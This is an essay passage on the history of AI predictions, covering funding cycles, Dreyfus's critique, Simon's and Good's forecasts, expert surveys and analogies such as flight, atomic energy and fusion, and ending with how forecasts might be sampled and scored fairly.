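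*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) suggests another way to test a historical pattern, by imagining that events had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would survive. The cycle of booms and busts does badly on this test. In 1973 the US Congress restricted the Pentagon's research agency to military work, partly because of worries about military influence on universities during the Vietnam War. American fear of Japan contributed a lot to the boom of the 1980s. With different politics, the dates would have changed and one of the booms might not have happened.

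Another bust is possible, but it wouldn't show that general intelligence is out of reach. Haigh points out that investors overbuilt American railways in the nineteenth century and bid internet shares up too high in the 1990s, but both technologies still transformed the economy. Galanos (2023) wants historians to stop organising the story of AI around winters and summers, partly because AI and the internet developed together. That connection is easy to miss in a history of AI funding, but language models could hardly exist without the web's text.

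### Why the promises sound familiar

David Edgerton, a historian of technology at King's College London, is suspicious of technological forecasts in general. In December 2017 he told a House of Lords committee that talk of a fourth industrial revolution driven by AI was "just reheated rhetoric from years ago". Computer Weekly reports that he quoted at length from Harold Wilson's 1963 speech about the "white heat" of technological revolution, which could have passed for one from 2017. Edgerton calls such ideas "passé futurism", according to a review in Strange Horizons.

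The Conversation complains that confidence about AI has begun to echo promises from nearly 60 years ago. That is a good reason to ignore the excitement, but old promises can still come true, and some of these look better now than they did for decades. In 1958 American newspapers reported that the perceptron, an early neural network, would lead to machines that could walk, talk, see and write. This was absurd as a forecast for the 1960s, but machines that use neural networks can now do all four.

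In *AI History Project*, Haigh explains the repetition by treating AI as a brand that people have attached to a series of different technologies since the 1950s, each time promising an imminent revolution. Meanwhile, most AI researchers were doing what Kuhn would have called normal science, with the usual courses, journals and conferences. If Haigh is right, the failure of a promise about rule-based programs is weak evidence about neural networks, because the two technologies have little in common except the name.

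The pioneers also had reasons to make big claims in public. The dissertation *Artificial Intelligence* examines Herbert Simon, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who were convinced that people misunderstood their work and responded by speculating repeatedly about how it would affect society. Galanos (2022) used historical research and interviews with AI specialists to study how such imagined futures affect present decisions, including whom to treat as an expert.

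In her New York Review of Books article *A Sort of Buzzing Inside My Head*, the historian of science Jessica Riskin argues that Alan Turing and the other founders of AI didn't believe intelligence was a real thing inside people, and that they thought something looks intelligent only to an observer who can't see the rules it follows. She concludes that their programme produced powerful engineering but brought nobody closer to understanding living intelligence, because they began by denying that there was anything to understand.

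This supports part of the theory-first view, since it suggests that today's AI isn't based on a theory of intelligence. But it doesn't show that AI can't match people at cognitive tasks. Riskin thinks a system that matched them at every task could still lack intelligence, so her argument is mostly about what the word "intelligence" should mean.

Haigh and Riskin also tested ChatGPT. In April 2023 Riskin gave it a simple chess problem from Turing's 1950 paper, and it chose the wrong move. For *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, Haigh wrote six variations on the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which a game-show contestant improves the odds by switching doors. Switching doesn't help in any of his versions, including one where the host opens a door and reveals the car, but ChatGPT recommended it every time. Haigh thought it unlikely that a technology so good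 at faking intelligence would be the best basis for real intelligence.

These were reasonable tests of the models available, but they turned out to be poor guides to later ones. Less than two years after Haigh's column appeared, language models were proving famous conjectures. Armstrong and colleagues had warned that historians, like physicists and mathematicians, are generally no more accurate about AI than anyone else. Haigh's training makes him a credible source on 1973 but gives him no special authority on what language models can become. A historian interviewed by The Bowdoin Orient (2026) was more careful, hesitating to predict anything because things so often turn out unexpectedly.

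### The early forecasts

Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources of many well-known forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Some were as bad as their reputation:

| Forecast | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Turing: by about 2000, a machine will fool an average questioner 30% of the time in five minutes | 1950 | Language models did it, more than 20 years late |
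| Simon: a computer will be world chess champion within 10 years | 1957 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon: machines will be capable of any work a man can do within 20 years | 1960 | Not yet |
| I. J. Good: machines will set off an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978 | 1962 | Not by then |
| Minsky: people will "substantially" solve the problem of AI within a generation | 1967 | Not by then |
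| Vernor Vinge: machines will exceed human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 1993 | Four years left |

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested Turing's forecast in 2025 by having judges talk to a person and a model for five minutes each. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time.

Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate Simon's 1960 forecast. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers. But this softens the forecast less than it may seem, because people can have a comparative advantage even in jobs that machines do better. Suppose a machine is ten times as productive as a person at accounting and twice as productive at driving a digger. If machines are scarce, it makes sense to use them for accounting and leave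 the digging to people. Simon was predicting which jobs people would keep, and he still thought machines would be technically capable of all of them.

Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing during the war, is a useful case because he kept revising his predicted date for machine intelligence. In 1959 he guessed it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he said 1978. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1962 and 1970 his date moved 16 years later, so the wait he expected grew by an average of one year per year, from 16 years to 24.

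The most extreme quotation of the period is probably unreliable. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. The article also gave Turing's first name as "Ronald" and suggested that a robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop is harder to score. Aventine's *Artificial Intelligence / Timeline* quotes its aims, which included making machines that use language, form concepts and "improve themselves". The organisers thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on one or more of these problems in a summer. Armstrong and colleagues call this prediction wildly inaccurate, but say it would have seemed the most reliable one available because it came from the people who knew most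 about the subject. The wording was modest enough, though, that a generous judge might count one good program as a success.

### Whether experts have always said twenty years

People often joke that AI has been twenty years away for seventy years, and there is some evidence for this. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 forecasts with dates and found that more than a third predicted human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Experts and non-experts gave similar answers, and the forecasts showed no sign of converging.

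The finding is weaker evidence of a permanent bias than the joke suggests. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. These people often knew one another or answered the same questions, so the collection contains far fewer independent opinions than forecasters.

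Muehlhauser also found that most of the optimism came between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon. The boom of the 1980s was about commercial expert systems. In 1977 McCarthy said AI would take between five and 500 years and needed "conceptual breakthroughs". He said it required "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first.

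Nor is it always a mistake to keep giving the same distance. If a breakthrough has the same chance k of arriving in any short period, the median wait is

ln(2) / k

however long people have already waited. With k at 3.5% a year, that is always about 20 years. A forecaster who believed this and learned nothing new would be right to repeat the same answer every year. Armstrong and Sotala's forecasters would have needed a reason to choose that value of k, though, and most of them didn't give one.

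Some recent forecasts have moved in the opposite direction from Good's. During 2026, Demis Hassabis moved his expected date for AGI earlier. This shows that he is responding to something, whether evidence or the general excitement.

### What Dreyfus saw, and what he missed

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who accused AI researchers of the first-step fallacy, made better predictions than most of the experts. He published the paper "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" in 1965 and the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. He saw quick early success followed by slow progress in game playing, translation and problem solving.

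Dreyfus blamed the assumption, held by most AI researchers of the time, that programmers could write down what people know as separate facts and rules. He thought people depend on a background of skill and experience that nobody can list. This background lets them notice what is relevant without first considering everything that isn't. A famous example from machine translation is the sentence "The box was in the pen." Readers see at once that the pen is probably a child's playpen. A program might manage this with a rule about the sizes of boxes and writing pens, but the rule would need exceptions for toy boxes and giant pens, and those would need further exceptions.

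Research over the next decades supported his view. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, from 1971, could discuss a simulated table of coloured blocks in good English. Researchers hoped to extend it to ordinary conversation but never managed to, and Winograd later admitted that its famous dialogue had followed a careful script. In the 1980s Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to encode everyday knowledge, and estimated that after about 2,000 person-years of work the system could learn the rest by reading. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules but has not reached that point.

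Dreyfus was less successful when he extended his argument from rules to computers. He argued that thinking requires a body and continual physical engagement with the world. Riskin describes how this inspired researchers in the 1980s to build robots, including Herbert, which collected empty soda cans from offices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But the systems that eventually handled ambiguity and context were language models, which have no bodies. They run on digital computers that follow exact rules of arithmetic, but nobody writes rules to give them their knowledge of playpens. Dreyfus was right that programmers couldn't list common sense, but he mistook this for a barrier to digital machines in general. He did allow that a very different kind of machine might succeed.

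He could still turn out to be right about physical skill, where Yann LeCun makes a similar argument today.

Armstrong and colleagues find the comparison with Dartmouth troubling because, by every reasonable measure, the experts should have been more reliable than Dreyfus, a philosopher with no technical background, but he was more reliable than they were. They think Dreyfus could have improved AI research if he had been less hostile to the researchers. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive at the time, but he isn't confident.

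Dreyfus probably succeeded partly because he explained why a particular method would fail and mostly avoided predicting dates. Experts seem to be bad at predicting when AI will arrive, but a claim about a method's weakness gives people something definite to look for. His success doesn't justify trusting every outsider who makes such a claim, since we remember him mainly because he was right.

### What surveys have asked

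Forecasts in the earliest known survey were more cautious than the famous quotations. In 1972 Donald Michie, who ran the AI laboratory at Edinburgh that Lighthill criticised, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The first group was wrong, and so were nearly all of the second, whose period ended in 2022, but the most common answer has not yet been proved wrong.

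In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Critics of language models often cite this figure. It is good evidence of what the respondents believed, but "current approaches" could mean larger pretraining runs or all the methods then in use, including reasoning models, which were only a few months old. A respondent could also give this answer and still expect AGI soon from a different approach.

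Katja Grace and colleagues asked a different question. Their most recent large survey, published in October 2025, dates from 2023 and covers 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Sarma and colleagues compare its median dates with those from a survey a year earlier:

| What the survey asked about | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
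| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 |

These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that does every task better should be able to do every occupation, yet the same group put the two events 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues add that asking about the same event in different ways can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The dates therefore mean little on their own. The change between the surveys is more informative, because the questions were essentially the same both times and ChatGPT appeared in between.

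Survey results also depend on who answers. Fisher and Severini point out that Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book on superintelligence, relied on surveys in which about 68% of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised. The response rate was only 31%, and people who think AGI is a serious topic are more likely to reply.

A better design would question the same people repeatedly and score their predictions of near-term events. The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from a panel of this kind in November 2025. These surveys all came before the mathematical proofs of 2026, and Grace's also came before reasoning models.

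### Whether the dispute is really about history

Fisher and Severini, who study government at Georgetown University, think much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone had the same technical knowledge. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", and then divide each camp by how confident its members are:

| | Weaker form | Stronger form |
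|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | AGI is likely, but nobody can guarantee it (Bostrom) | A radical transformation is inevitable (Vinge) |
| Skeptics | Long-range forecasts are possible, but the popular ones use the wrong curves (Theodore Modis) | Nobody can usefully forecast so far ahead (the philosopher Margaret Boden) |

Fisher and Severini trace the dispute to three questions. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and would we recognise it? How far ahead can anyone sensibly forecast? Will innovation speed up, continue steadily or stagnate? The third depends on whether new ideas arrive faster than the bottlenecks they have to overcome. Fisher and Severini think that science cannot prove an answer to any of these questions, and that the belief that AGI is near depends on favourable answers to all three.

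The results of 2026 weaken this argument but don't refute it. Some of the sceptics' claims turned out to be technical. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that when nobody has good data on the desired outcome, AI must learn from how people act, and so won't do better than people. That condition mostly doesn't hold in mathematics, because a program can check a proof, and AI has gone beyond anything people had done there. Forecasters no longer need to settle whether a machine that proves the Riemann hypothesis is intelligent before they can predict what it will do, though philosophers can still ask.

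People who expect AGI also have less to prove than they once did. Hassabis's forecast of two to three years needs only a judgement about whether AI research will stall before the end of the decade, whereas a forecast for 2060 may need a theory of how technology develops over generations. His forecast doesn't require all technology to grow exponentially, although bottlenecks elsewhere could still delay the effects on society, which are Fisher and Severini's main subject.

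Experts also change their minds when AI improves, as the 13-year shift in forecasts between Grace's surveys suggests, so their differences are probably not purely philosophical.

Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, even when they agree on definitions. Assumptions about history probably explain part of this disagreement. Another part may come from unanswered technical questions, such as whether training on checkable problems will improve work that no program can check.

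Fisher and Severini also argue that if companies and governments believe AGI is inevitable, they will race to build it first, which makes it more likely to arrive. Recent results strengthen this argument. Today's forecasts help attract hundreds of billions of dollars, which Simon's forecasts in 1960 did not. That money helps make the forecasts accurate, so the failures of the 1960s are a less reliable guide to them.

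### Four favourite analogies

Sarma and colleagues think historical analogies have limited value because AGI would be unprecedented. People on every side use them anyway, and four are especially common.

**Steam engines.** Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot founded the theory of heat engines in 1824. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that nobody can build a thing without a theory of it. But Newcomen didn't work in complete ignorance, because natural philosophers had already shown that air has weight and can push a piston into a vacuum. The later theory also supplied something that tinkering could not. The greatest possible efficiency of a heat engine is

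1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine running between 100°C and 20°C can turn at most about 21% of its heat into work. Newcomen's managed less than 1%, so engineers who knew the formula could see how much room remained. AI developers have built the engine, but they have no such formula for intelligence.

Haigh mentions the old argument that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, so a machine need not think the way people do. Optimists also like that flight came much sooner than predicted. In an October 1903 editorial, the *New York Times* suggested that a flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop, and the Wright brothers flew 69 days later. Wilbur Wright had said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years.

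The details give some support to people who think current AI lacks an ingredient. The Wrights' 1901 glider produced far less lift than they expected from the standard equation

lift = k × area × speed² × lift coefficient

The Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, tested some 200 wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel and found that the accepted value of k in the lift equation, 0.005, was about 50% too high. They also worked out how to control an aircraft in three dimensions, which most of their rivals had neglected. Samuel Langley had an engine about four times as powerful as theirs, but his machine fell into the Potomac River twice in the autumn of 1903. More power wasn't enough, but the brothers found what was missing in only a few years.

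**Atomic energy.** In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and, by his own account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street soon afterwards. If each splitting atom makes two others split, the number doubles at every step, and after 80 steps it reaches

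2⁸⁰ ≈ 10²⁴

which is about as many atoms as there are in half a kilogram of uranium.

People who expect AGI soon tell this story to show how quickly an expert's denial can fail. Rutherford's took longer to fail than the story suggests, because Szilard didn't know which element would work. In 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium splits, and the first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after the speech. Rutherford was also right that the method he knew, firing particles at atoms one at a time, used far more energy than it released. But he wrongly assumed that nobody would find another method soon, and a critic who is entirely right about language models could make the same mistake today.

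Sceptics prefer the example of nuclear fusion. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. In 2022, a laboratory experiment first released more energy than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but the lasers had drawn about a hundred times that much from the grid. Physicists had known from the start that fusion was possible, because it powers the Sun, and they had a good theory of the conditions a reactor needs. Experiments improved more than a thousandfold on the main measure of those conditions between the 1960s and the 1990s.

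Fusion research shows that a proof of principle and rapid measured progress do not guarantee early success. It also shows how much a forecast depends on funding. In 1976 American planners gave several dates for a demonstration reactor, each tied to a different budget, and warned that with the smallest budget there might never be one. AI companies, by contrast, have received more money from investors than almost any research programme in history.

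### Choosing cases fairly

Optimists can quote many failed predictions by sceptics, such as Rutherford and the *New York Times*, and sceptics can quote many by optimists, such as Simon and Bhabha. These quotations are famous because they were wrong, so they don't show how often either side is right. Sceptics about new technology could be right 90% of the time and still make enough wrong predictions to fill a book, and the book would look much the same if they were right only half the time.

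A single historical example can support opposite conclusions. The writer deBoer recalls that the physicist Albert Michelson said in 1899 that scientists had discovered all of the more important fundamental laws. A sceptic can cite this remark against people who think language models are nearly the final answer. But quantum theory began the following year and relativity six years later, so someone who expects a new AI paradigm soon can cite Michelson's remark too.

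How Simon's predictions are judged also depends on which other predictions they are grouped with. Haigh notes that forecasters in the same era also made overly optimistic predictions about computer graphics, databases and communication by computer, which reality eventually met and surpassed. Simon's predictions are therefore part of a much better record if the category is computing rather than early AI, where the record is bad.

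A fair sample would need a list of forecasts compiled before anyone knew the results, including the dull successes and the projects that people abandoned and forgot. Each forecast would need a date and a clear test, and a forecast whose deadline hasn't passed would count as unresolved. Forecasts of "a machine that thinks" would need to be kept separate from forecasts of a chess champion, because people will never agree on when a machine has begun to think.

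It would also need many cases. If someone wants to estimate the share of forecasts that came true to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, the required number of independent cases is about

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

The debate about AGI usually relies on four or five.

Suitable lists of predictions exist. In 1964, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation published a study in which panels of experts estimated dates for dozens of possible developments, including automatic translation and controlled fusion. Scoring every prediction in a few such lists would be a better guide to how far to trust today's forecasts than citing Rutherford and Simon again.
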